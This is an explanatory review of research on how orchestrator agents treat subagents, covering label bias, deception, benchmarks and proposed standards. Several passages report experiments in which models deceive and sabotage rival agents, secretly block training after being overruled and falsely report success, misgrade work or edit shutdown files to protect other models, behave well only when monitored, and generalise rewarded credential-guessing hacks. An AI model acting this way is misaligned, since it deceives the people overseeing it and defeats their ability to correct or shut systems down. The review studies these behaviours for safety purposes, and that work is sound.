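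In 180 of the runs, the agents lived together in a building whose management system made increasingly abusive demands. It told them to disclose sexual details, choose punishments for one another and finally send someone out into the freezing cold. The agents could speak publicly, whisper to particular agents, or write private thoughts that only the researcher saw. Fukui scored each run with a "dissociation index":

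$$DI = z(\text{private}) + z(\text{protective}) - z(\text{sexual})$$

The terms are the share of actions that were private thoughts and the numbers of protective and sexual words. Each $z$ is how many standard deviations a run's value is above or below the average across runs. With the ethical rules in place, the index averaged 0.65 under a hidden orchestrator and −0.34 under a visible leader. That gap is about one standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Visible leaders and leaderless groups didn't differ significantly.

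The table shows how much agents in each role kept to themselves, again with the ethical rules.

| Role | Private share of actions | Words spoken publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Worker under a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Worker under a hidden orchestrator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Member of a leaderless group | 6.1% | 1,336 |

The hidden orchestrator's prompt told it that the other members couldn't directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly. This is a simpler explanation of its behavior than Fukui's interpretation, which is that it retreated into private thought because it held power it couldn't acknowledge. If all five agents acted equally often, the orchestrator itself accounts for about half of the difference in private thoughts between hidden and visible leadership.

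The effect on workers is harder to explain this way, because their prompts didn't specify who could see their statements. They wrote more private thoughts than members of leaderless groups and differed more from one another. They also used fewer protective words, averaging 24.0, compared with 30.7 in leaderless groups and 26.1 under a visible leader. Fukui considers this drop harmful, but protective words also raise the dissociation index, so a high score is hard to interpret.

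Fukui used the other 185 runs to test whether hiding the orchestrator affected useful work. Teams reviewed a software specification, which in 125 runs contained three planted errors: a contradiction, a security flaw and a hidden form of employee surveillance. By Fukui's scoring, all 125 teams found at least one error, whichever kind of leadership they had. Fukui concludes that tests of output can miss changes in how agents behave internally. But the scoring only matched keywords, and it also produced hits in all 60 reviews of specifications with no planted errors, so the perfect score isn't evidence that hiding the orchestrator was harmless. The index also came from a different task, so the results don't show that private behavior can change while the quality of the same work stays constant.

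These experiments can't show that orchestrators tend to mislead subagents, because Fukui designed the deception. They do suggest that workers may fail to notice it. A keyword search of the workers' writing found no sign that any of them suspected a hidden orchestrator, although a worker could have expressed suspicion in other words. In the earlier example, lying stopped being worthwhile once subagents caught it often enough. Detection would be a weak protection if subagents behaved like Fukui's workers.

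The simulations only loosely resemble real work. A coding subagent gets a delegation message, so it can usually tell that another agent or a person is directing it. It also rarely spends 15 turns in a group discussion under threat. Fukui acknowledges that the simulations were much simpler than deployed systems and that other models might react differently.

### Judging a subagent by its label

An orchestrator can also be misled about its subagents. In many systems it sees a label for each one, such as the model's name, before it sees any of that subagent's work. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much these labels affect whose advice an orchestrator follows. They ran eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, without further training, in three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools and subagents).

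Each of their 1,890 tasks includes a hidden danger. In one, a user wants to free up disk space with an installed cleaning tool, but the tool's script deletes every cache directory. The orchestrator has four subagents. One is privately instructed to act in a risky way, such as ignoring dangers or carrying out the attack, while the other three try to help the user. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so harm occurs only through a subagent it authorized.

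The labels showed the subagent's model, its tier (top-level or cheaper), or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. Mao and colleagues compared true labels with false ones:

| False label | Effect on the risky subagent | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family reversed | Orchestrator obtains its risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Model family reversed | It receives work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
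| Model family reversed | Its response governs what the team does | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Two model names exchanged | It receives work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier reversed | Orchestrator includes it in the first call | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier reversed | Its response governs what the team does | 14.6% | 18.5% |

Labels seem to have a large effect on whom the orchestrator asks and a smaller one on whose answer it acts on. Some of this effect may come from the subagents themselves, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the subagents change along with the labels. For instance, a true label goes with a team of models from several companies, while the reversed label goes with four copies of one model. A cleaner test would change only the labels.

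Orchestrators also seemed to favor their own model family when subagents differed in more than their labels. In teams drawn from several families, the subagent from the orchestrator's family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would give it. This could be bias, or the orchestrator might have had good reason to expect that subagent to do better.

Orchestrators often adopted a subagent's risky response, or let it govern the team's actions, even when another subagent contradicted it. They did so 72.0% of the time on average across 16 combinations of model and harness, with rates from 48.0% to 100%. Such contradictions were fairly rare, however. Of 27,826 valid runs, Mao and colleagues count 760 in which a subagent kept its authority after evidence had contradicted it.

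Good final results can hide this kind of misjudgment. In the OpenCode harness, Kimi K2.6 followed the risky subagent in every such case, yet it had the second-lowest final-harm score among eight models. A reward based only on the final state would therefore often give an orchestrator no reason to weigh evidence better.

### How a good worker gets overruled

The same bias could hurt a subagent that does good work under an unfamiliar name. Mao and colleagues studied whether orchestrators follow a dangerous subagent, so they didn't test this directly. But in their tasks, following that subagent usually meant passing over a better one. When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The other outcomes weren't all harmful, because an orchestrator can reject bad advice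 without adopting the best alternative.

A label can still be a useful clue. Suppose a famous model is right about 80% of the programs it checks and an obscure one is right about 70%. They disagree about whether a program is safe, so exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent and the orchestrator knows nothing else, the chance that the famous model is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

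Suppose the obscure model points to a line that deletes the user's files. If it is nine times as likely to produce evidence like this when it is right as when it is wrong, the chance that it is right rises from 37% to 84%. An orchestrator that still trusts the more famous model would be wrong in most disagreements of this kind.

Outcome training could correct the bias if the wrong choice lowered the reward. But if the grader only checks how much disk space is free, the tool that deletes everything gets full marks. The obscure model's warning then looks like an unnecessary delay, and under a cost-adjusted reward the orchestrator might learn to stop consulting that model, starving it even if it never made a mistake.

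Consulting more subagents helps only partly. Among tasks where at least one subagent gave an unsafe response, orchestrators adopted an unsafe recommendation in 63.8% when they could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 33.5% when they had to consult all four. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread through the team's work fell by only five percentage points. When the orchestrator corrected course mattered more. In tasks where all four subagents responded and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% if the orchestrator corrected course before its first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

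The harness also affects which subagents' responses reach the orchestrator. A safer response reached it in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode but in 20.0% in OpenClaw, even though OpenClaw had launched every subagent the orchestrator requested. An orchestrator that doesn't act on a subagent's warning may therefore never have received it, rather than having overruled the subagent.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with one orchestrator, MiniMax M3. Hiding the labels made it notice risks more often in every harness, although final harm rose slightly in two of the three. Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three, perhaps because it made the risky subagent more credible. Requiring a check before any action improved most measures in two harnesses but worsened most in OpenClaw, where few safe responses came back. In OpenCode, the check also increased the time per task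 from 153 to 341 seconds.

### Noticing that a source lies

An orchestrator that ignores labels still has to find out which subagents are reliable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts follow a script, and one lies at a fixed rate. The agent can't check the facts itself, and Anthropic doesn't warn it that a scout might lie. But the reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

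Newer models generally did better. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. An orchestrator that can't tell which subagent is lying may blame the wrong one for a failure or keep relying on the one that caused it.

Real orchestrators often have less evidence for judging reports, because they divide work so that subagents don't repeat each other. In the board-member task, each subagent might get its own batch of companies, so no two reports would contradict each other. The orchestrator could deliberately create some overlap. If a subagent invents the answers for 5 of its 50 companies, and a second subagent rechecks 10 chosen at random, the recheck has about a 69% chance of including at least one invented answer.

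The second subagent should ideally run on a different model. Anthropic found that copies of the same model often make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of their code the same name. Two copies could also invent the same wrong answer, and the orchestrator might then take their agreement as confirmation. Mao and colleagues also found that after a correction from a subagent in the same model family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family.

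More suspicion doesn't always help. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favored the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that should have been enough to identify the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

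A group can fail this test because an agent doesn't mention its decisive fact, or because the others don't believe it. When three subagents agree and a fourth has found something they didn't look for, an orchestrator could wrongly disbelieve the fourth. If it learned to distrust every unusual report, it would catch more lies but also reject more findings like that one. Anthropic argues that models need to adjust their trust to the situation, because making them more or less trusting overall would fix one problem and worsen the other.

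### Naming a chief executive

Anthropic also tested whether putting one agent in charge helps a large team. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams, and gave others a list of roles such as programming and play-testing. In the rest, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

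The instructions made little difference. After 12 hours, all three kinds of group had produced bad games that were hard to understand and ran at a speed unsuited to people. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged only a small share of their proposed changes into the shared code, especially in larger groups. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

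The chief executive is the agent most like an orchestrator in these experiments, but Anthropic doesn't describe how that agent treated the ones under it. The published figures on coordination are averages over all three kinds of group, so they can't show whether a chief executive gave some agents too little work or ignored their results. The experiment shows only that giving an agent authority doesn't by itself make a team work well.

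### Agents that sabotage their rivals

The most hostile behavior in Anthropic's experiments happened between agents of equal rank. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate a program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

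Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. They also deceived one another. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents ended these conflicts with a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. They apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, though the Rust agent looked for a test that seemed neutral but would favor Rust. The losers then gave up their assignments, so a peaceful settlement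 could still leave a user's instructions unfulfilled.

These agents were peers, and each could finish its task only if the others failed. None had delegated work to another or depended on another's result, whereas an orchestrator normally does better when its subagents succeed. The experiment shows that models can deceive and disable agents that get in their way, but it isn't evidence that orchestrators do this to their subagents. Models can also side with each other, and Anthropic treats protecting another model against a user's instructions as a form of misalignment.

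A costly subagent could resemble a rival if several subagents draw on the same limited budget. Even then, an orchestrator that can stop a subagent would not need to sabotage it. It would have more reason to deceive a subagent it wanted to keep working, for example by giving it a false deadline.

### The missing link to outcome-only training

None of these sources tests whether outcome-only training leads orchestrators to mislead their subagents. Fukui wrote the deception into the prompts, and Mao and colleagues studied finished models. Anthropic compared generations of Claude that differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one reward. Training may well have influenced how all these models treat other agents, but testing this would require comparing the same orchestrator's delegation messages before and after outcome-only training.

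The closest evidence concerns a different kind of misconduct, guessing login credentials. According to Anthropic, some of the computer-use tasks on which it trained Mythos 5.1 rewarded such guessing, and the model then did it in other situations too. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such hacks, and it temporarily removed those environments from future training. If false messages to subagents helped the team, an orchestrator could similarly learn to send them, without anyone intending it, and do so in other situations.

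## How an orchestrator should treat a failing or costly subagent

If training can unintentionally teach an orchestrator to send false messages, developers need to decide which messages, restarts and cancellations to discourage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published relevant guidance, but it is clearer about who gives the orders than about what to do when a subagent fails. The experiments below used prompted models and mostly concern a fault outside the four behaviors, in which a model protects another model against the user's wishes.

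### What developers already ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and the company uses it in training. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, Anthropic's terms for the businesses and people whose instructions Claude normally follows. The subagents' replies count as information, not instructions, so a subagent can report that it needs more time but can't order the orchestrator to keep it running.

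Anthropic also wants Claude to apply the same core values to other AI systems as to humans in the same roles, while allowing for relevant differences. One of those values is that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it’s interacting with". Together, these passages rule out giving a subagent a false deadline when delegating a task. But the passage on subagents doesn't cover when to stop one or which failures to report, and Anthropic says it will probably give more detailed guidance on such settings later.

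OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command covering instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal independently. By the same logic, an orchestrator shouldn't decide for itself to spend a user's money on a subagent's welfare. OpenAI's guidance for developers recommends giving each subagent a clear question and expected result, and keeping short or dependent steps in the main agent. This would prevent some failures that an orchestrator might otherwise blame on a subagent.

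The most detailed proposal is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind. They argue that a delegator should be able to switch workers partway through a task, but should account for what the switch wastes. The delegator can automatically reassign a failed subtask if it is reversible, but must stop immediately or ask a human if it is irreversible and critical. Waiting periods or rising fees could keep a task from bouncing between barely qualified workers.

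For markets where agents bid for work, Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts to protect the worker as strongly as the delegator, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. Compensation means little to a subagent that owns nothing, but renegotiation is easy to apply to subagents, because they can ask for more budget when a task is harder than it looked. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to happen often.

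### What does an orchestrator owe a subagent?

One view is that an orchestrator owes a subagent nothing, because a subagent is a tool and only the user's result, money and knowledge matter. The best argument for this view is that anything spent for the subagent's sake is the user's money, spent without the user's agreement. The view also fits Anthropic's report that today's agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they treat one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Under this view, it is still wrong to withhold resources from a good subagent or hide a restart that affects the result, since both hurt the user, but it is acceptable to give a subagent a false deadline if that works.

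Another view is that a subagent is a working partner whose reports are reliable only if the orchestrator tells it the truth. Suppose a subagent has an hour to check some code, but the orchestrator tells it that it has ten minutes. The subagent skips the slow tests and reports that the code passes. The orchestrator may then mistake this for the result of a full check. This argument holds even if the subagent never discovers the lie, so it applies to frozen subagents too.

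The subagent is also unlikely to object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop junior staff from raising concerns. Subagents may have a similar problem, because language models tend to please whoever instructs them.

Another argument for the partner view is that rewarding an orchestrator for lying to subagents might make it more willing to lie to users. This draws on Askell and Carlsmith, who write that training Claude in even a narrow behavior often changes its broader understanding of what it is. The argument is plausible, but none of the research on orchestrators described here has tested it.

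The third possibility is that a subagent has interests of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't want to overstate or dismiss the chance that Claude is a moral patient, meaning something whose treatment matters for its own sake (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it is conscious at 15–20%, and that the researcher Kyle Fish estimated 15% in 2025. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV both reject the idea. A model's estimate about itself is weak evidence, since training shapes what it says.

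Even if we don't know whether subagents have interests, precautions that take almost no effort or compute are worth taking as long as the chance isn't negligible. For example, an orchestrator can avoid abusive messages and keep a transcript instead of deleting it. Anthropic took a similar approach in November 2026, when it banned users from sustained, needless cruelty to Claude but exempted ordinary frustration and model testing. This argument doesn't justify precautions that take a lot of effort or compute, such as keeping a useless subagent running. Ending a run may not even harm a subagent with interests, because the model's weights remain and a saved transcript may allow someone to resume the run.

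All three views support reporting failures honestly to the user and shutting down subagents whose work is no longer needed. A user who doesn't know about a failure can't judge the result, and a forgotten subagent can keep spending money or changing files. Leaving a subagent to work on something nobody will read doesn't benefit the subagent either.

The views differ on harmless fictions. Suppose an orchestrator falsely tells a subagent that a hospital will use its code, to make it more careful. This is fine on the tool view if it works, but a mistake on the partner view, because the subagent might waste time on medical privacy rules or leave out a feature that a hospital wouldn't want. Someone worried about the subagent's interests might accept this fiction but not a more distressing one, such as that patients will die if the code fails.

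The three views also differ on needless deletion. If a subagent is a tool, there is no reason to keep its transcript once nobody needs it for an audit. If it is a partner, it might still learn from the transcript. If it has interests, deletion could be an irreversible harm. A user's request to erase private data would be a good reason to delete the transcript on any of these views.

### Protecting a model against the user

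Concern for other models can also go wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as research agents in a simulated AI company. The agent's team planned to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had objected that this would leave that model unable to say it withdrew its consent, but the project lead had overruled the agent.

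In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros where the training program would look for its data. The training then ran normally but removed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. But those ten did block or change the training without permission and then tell the team, in between 2 of 20 runs (Claude Opus 4.7) and 13 of 20 (Claude Opus 4.6). Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario by trying it on particular models, so the rates don't reliably show which model is worst. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

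A second experiment bears on how an orchestrator might grade a subagent. Models judged 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. Its error rate was 27.8% when the prompt gave no consequence, and 16.7% when it was told that the "compliant" label would be used to train the refusals away. GPT-5.5's error rate was 11.1% when told that the "non-compliant" label would be used this way.

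Giving the judges an explicit option to decline helped, but under the same warning Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 4.4% of calls and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. The judges seem to have been protecting a kind of behavior they approved of rather than a particular model, and eight of the transcripts were about surveillance, not AI welfare. Still, an orchestrator that knows a bad grade will get a subagent shut down could have a similar motive to misreport the subagent's work.

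*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* tests that situation more directly by repeating experiments that Potter and colleagues ran earlier in 2026. In one, a model grades 20 answers by another AI agent and can see that a low score will shut that agent down. The answers are bad enough that an honest grader would fail the agent. In other experiments, the model can edit the file that controls the shutdown or copy the agent's weights to another server. The model also receives a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which reflects how well the two have worked together.

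In 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust level, the five models tended to favor the other agent, and more so when the trust score was high. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size, and Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points.

The models would therefore probably give less of this protection to a subagent with a record of failure than to a reliable one. They also protected an AI agent about as much as a human colleague who faced dismissal, so the behavior doesn't look like special loyalty to other AIs.

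Further training didn't remove the tendency in OLMo-3-7B, the one small model tested at several stages. The combined rate of four kinds of misconduct was 16.3% after the first stage and 15.1% after the last. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate of behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, so a developer who checked only for copied weights would have overestimated the improvement.

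None of these models had delegated work to the model it protected, and the scenarios were artificial. *The Law of Stop* (2026) likewise cautions that experiments on resisting shutdown show that the behavior is possible, but not that it is common. Even so, these results suggest a limit on any concern for subagents. An orchestrator may openly object to stopping a subagent, or decline to take part, but it shouldn't secretly keep the subagent running or falsify its record.

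### A standard for each behavior

To avoid starving subagents, an orchestrator should let budget follow evidence and revisit its decisions. A failure is evidence against a subagent only if it had the tools, context and time the task required. Even fair evidence can be unlucky, so a dropped subagent should sometimes get another trial. Suppose the trial costs $c$, has a chance $q$ of showing that the subagent is worth using, and would then save $g$ on each of $N$ remaining tasks. It is worthwhile if

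$$qgN > c$$

If the trial costs $5 and has a 10% chance of revealing a saving of $1 per task, it pays for itself on average when more than 50 tasks remain. An orchestrator with one task left has no such reason to try again. A new version of the subagent's model or a lower price would also justify another trial.

The orchestrator should log every restart and tell the user about one if knowing about it could change what the user does, for instance because it added noticeably to the bill, left something out or changed something outside the system. A network request that succeeded on its second try belongs only in the log. Anthropic acknowledges that handing work to subagents makes it harder for users to understand and steer the work, which makes the orchestrator's own account more important.

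Restarts can also make a result look more reliable than it is. Suppose each faulty version of a program has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the orchestrator restarts the work until a version passes, up to a limit of five versions, the chance that it accepts a faulty one when all five would be faulty is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A user who hears only that the program passed would trust the test too much.

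A delegation message should contain no claim the orchestrator believes to be false, and it should include any fact the subagent needs. The orchestrator can write "Check this as carefully as you would for a hospital" to ask for the same care without falsely claiming that the work is for a hospital. If it isn't sure how much time is left, it can give an estimate and label it as one. Developers sometimes need to deceive a subagent to test it, for example by planting an error in its files, but a person should authorize that and keep a record.

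The tool view gives the weakest support for this standard, since some lies to subagents would help the user. An orchestrator should still adopt the standard because it usually can't tell in advance which lies are harmless. A false statement may affect choices that the subagent never mentions in its summary.

Finally, to avoid abandonment, the orchestrator should make sure every subagent ends, along with any it started. It should then check for side effects, such as edited files, running programs, payments or permissions that are still active. It should keep or discard the partial work and record which it did. Frameworks handle cancellation differently by default, so a stop command may not do all of this.

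### One stuck coding subagent

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to move an online shop to a new payment system, and the orchestrator gives the refund code to a subagent. The subagent has spent $4 and edited nine files, but the same two tests have failed three times. The orchestrator estimates that continuing has a 0.5 chance of success for another $2, while a replacement has a 0.7 chance for $5, as in the earlier example of a stuck subagent. Subtracting 0.05 per dollar from each chance gives 0.45 for replacing the subagent and 0.40 for continuing, so replacing it looks slightly better.

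Before acting on this, the orchestrator reads the subagent's last output. The failing tests need an access key for the payment company's test system, and the delegation message didn't include one. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the subagent, and a replacement given the same message would get stuck in the same place. If adding the key raises the chance of success to 0.8 for another $2, continuing is now worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. The orchestrator sends the key and says that it should have been in the original message.

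After the extra $2, one test passes but the partial-refund test still fails. The subagent has had a fair attempt, so the orchestrator can reasonably replace it. The orchestrator stops the subagent, shuts down a test server that was still running, and confirms that all the refunds went to the test system. If any had gone to real customers, it would have needed to ask the user before letting another subagent work on the payment code.

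The orchestrator keeps six files whose tests pass and saves the other edits separately, with a note on why it set them aside. It tells the replacement subagent what the first one tried and which test failed, without claiming to know the cause or inventing a deadline.

The replacement finishes the job for $5. In the final report, the orchestrator tells the user that refunds took two attempts and cost $11, and that partial refunds were the hard part. The user may want to test those by hand before opening the shop.

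### Does this cost too much?

Even for a large team, most of this checking and reporting adds little overhead. Suppose 1,000 subagents each use 100,000 tokens, for a total of 100 million. If 50 of them fail and the orchestrator spends 5,000 tokens closing each one, that adds 250,000 tokens, or 0.25%. Ordinary software can log the restarts without using any tokens, and one sentence in the final report can cover many similar failures.

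Tomašev and colleagues sensibly propose limiting the work further with a "complexity floor". Tasks below it, which are short, predictable and unimportant, can skip the elaborate delegation procedures. If a subagent fails to look up a date, the orchestrator need only log the failure, but it should properly check the work of a subagent that has spent an hour editing payment code.

This standard still has drawbacks. Giving a dropped subagent another trial will often confirm that the orchestrator was right to drop it. Telling the truth can also mean losing a gain that a lie would have produced, as with the false deadline in the earlier example. The orchestrator can recover some of that gain by asking for a first answer within ten minutes, then deciding whether to allow more time. If that works less well than the lie, the user gets a worse result, and a developer who adopts this standard should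 accept that some tasks will fail because of it.

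## Tests for starving, silent restarts, misleading and abandonment

To test whether an orchestrator meets these standards, researchers have to score how it treats its subagents as well as what the team produces. None of the benchmarks below does this for all four behaviors, but several do it in part.

### What SwarmBench scores

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ready-made models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. The orchestrator chooses subagents from six cheaper models, using a short description of each, and gives them roles, tools and work. It can't use tools or answer by itself, and it sees only part of the task's context. In a treasure hunt, for example, it directs scouts to find keys and open chests, and carriers to bring the chests back to base.

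The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models. The tasks mainly test how well an orchestrator divides work (downloading files), delegates (the treasure hunt) and combines results (wide search).

| Orchestrator | Average of eight tasks | Downloading files | Treasure hunt | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 10.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 2.4 | 31.7 |
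| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 67.1 | 0.8 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

Newer models have since overtaken these. Kimi K2.5 came ninth of ten, even though Moonshot AI trained it to coordinate subagents and it kept more of them running at once than any other model. In Moonshot AI's own test on WideSearch, the source of SwarmBench's wide-search tasks, the model's swarm scored 79.0% on the same measure. SwarmBench used a sample of 50 questions, weaker subagents and different software, so a low score may be weak evidence about the orchestrator itself.

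Gao and colleagues also had a language model score each orchestrator's handling of the work from 0 to 100. They told it to penalize vague assignments, poorly chosen subagents and ignored results, so the scores are relevant to starving and abandonment. Orchestrators did worst at combining results. The scoring instructions don't mention false statements to subagents or restarts that the orchestrator leaves out of its final answer. SwarmBench also doesn't let orchestrators do the work themselves, so it can't detect one that would starve all its subagents by working alone.

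Some poor delegation may come from a lack of information. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 notes drawn from earlier runs, its scores rose on all four tasks they tried. The most useful notes described what each subagent model had done well or badly.

### Finding the agent at fault

Other researchers have tried to identify which agent caused a team to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. (This is a different Zhang from the two named earlier.) Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the team succeed. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

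Scores have improved since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traced how results passed between agents and showed a model only the relevant steps in detail. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found the right agent in 69.6% of Who&When cases and the right step in 46.2%. Long runs are still hard. On *LongRCA Bench* (2026), where runs average 156 steps, the method found the exact step in only 22% to 24% of cases with two smaller models.

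These methods could show whether a subagent failed because of its instructions, which would help detect starving and misleading. However, the Who&When logs contain only what the agents wrote, not the inputs they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs make at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the inputs. Removing them cut one method's accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure from 30% to 19%.

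The rule for assigning blame also matters. Under TraceElephant's rule, if a subagent makes a mistake that the orchestrator was responsible for catching, the fault lies with the orchestrator at the moment it misses it. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), human reviewers blamed the orchestrator for an average of 67.7% of failures across four systems. The paper attributes this partly to subagents' errors passing through the orchestrator, which has to deal with them.

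All of these methods start from a failed task, so they don't apply when an orchestrator hides a restart and the team still succeeds.

### A record of every event

Zhang's survey of multi-agent training comes with an open format for orchestration traces. Each trace lists events, links between them, rewards and costs. Events include starting and ending a subagent, sending a message, returning a result and combining results. Developers can store messages and tool results separately, which lets them publish a trace without revealing private text.

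This makes some abandonment easy to find, since a program can list every subagent that started but never ended or whose result never reached the final answer. The listed event types don't include a restart, so testers should add a link from each replacement to the subagent it replaced. The program supplied to check traces only verifies their structure, so it can't detect whether the software left an event out.

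| Instrument | Starving | Silent restart | Misleading | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmBench | Partly, through delegation scores | No | No | Partly, if the orchestrator ignores a result |
| Failure attribution | Only if it makes the task fail | Not if the task succeeds | Only if it makes the task fail and the log includes inputs | Only if it makes the task fail |
| Trace format | Shows who got work, but not who needed more | Shows the new run, but not whether the user heard about it | Only with the text of the messages | Yes, if the log is complete |

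### A test for starving

The test gives an orchestrator two subagents that produce identical results but have different names or prices. Scripting the subagents would keep everything else the same. Mao and colleagues also changed subagents' labels, but in their examples the team changed too.

In the simplest version, only one subagent can have a particular subtask. If the two also have equally familiar names and equal prices, and testers shuffle their order, each should get the subtask about half the time. Testers then give one subagent an obscure name and see whether its share falls. The number of runs needed in each arm (with and without the obscure name) is

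$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 387 runs per arm. If the orchestrator can split a budget between the subagents, testers can compare average shares instead, which usually takes fewer runs because a split varies less than an all-or-nothing choice.

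A shift caused by the name alone is a bias. A shift caused by price is harder to interpret, because choosing the cheaper of two identical subagents is sensible if the orchestrator has to economize. The price test therefore needs another condition in which the expensive subagent is worth the money. For example, it might raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points but cost only as much as a 5-point increase is worth. An orchestrator that still avoids it is giving it too little work.

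Testers should also check for the hot stove effect. They could disable one subagent's tool during its first subtask, restore the tool, and tell the orchestrator what happened. If many similar subtasks remain, the orchestrator should try that subagent again.

### A test for silent restarts

This test makes a subagent fail, lets the orchestrator recover, and compares the log with the final report. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a suitable way to cause failures. A program between the agents can make a delegation time out, delay a reply by about 15 seconds, or send a task to the wrong agent, without changing the agents. The failure should affect only the first attempt. In OrchestraBench, Chen and colleagues put failures in the prompt, so the same failure recurred on every retry.

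Testers would include four kinds of run:

- A restart leaves part of the result missing.
- A restart adds noticeably to the bill.
- A network request succeeds on its second try.
- Nothing fails.

Only the first two belong in the final report. Runs without failures show whether an orchestrator reports restarts that never happened. The surrounding software should keep the log, since an orchestrator that hides a restart could also omit it from its own notes.

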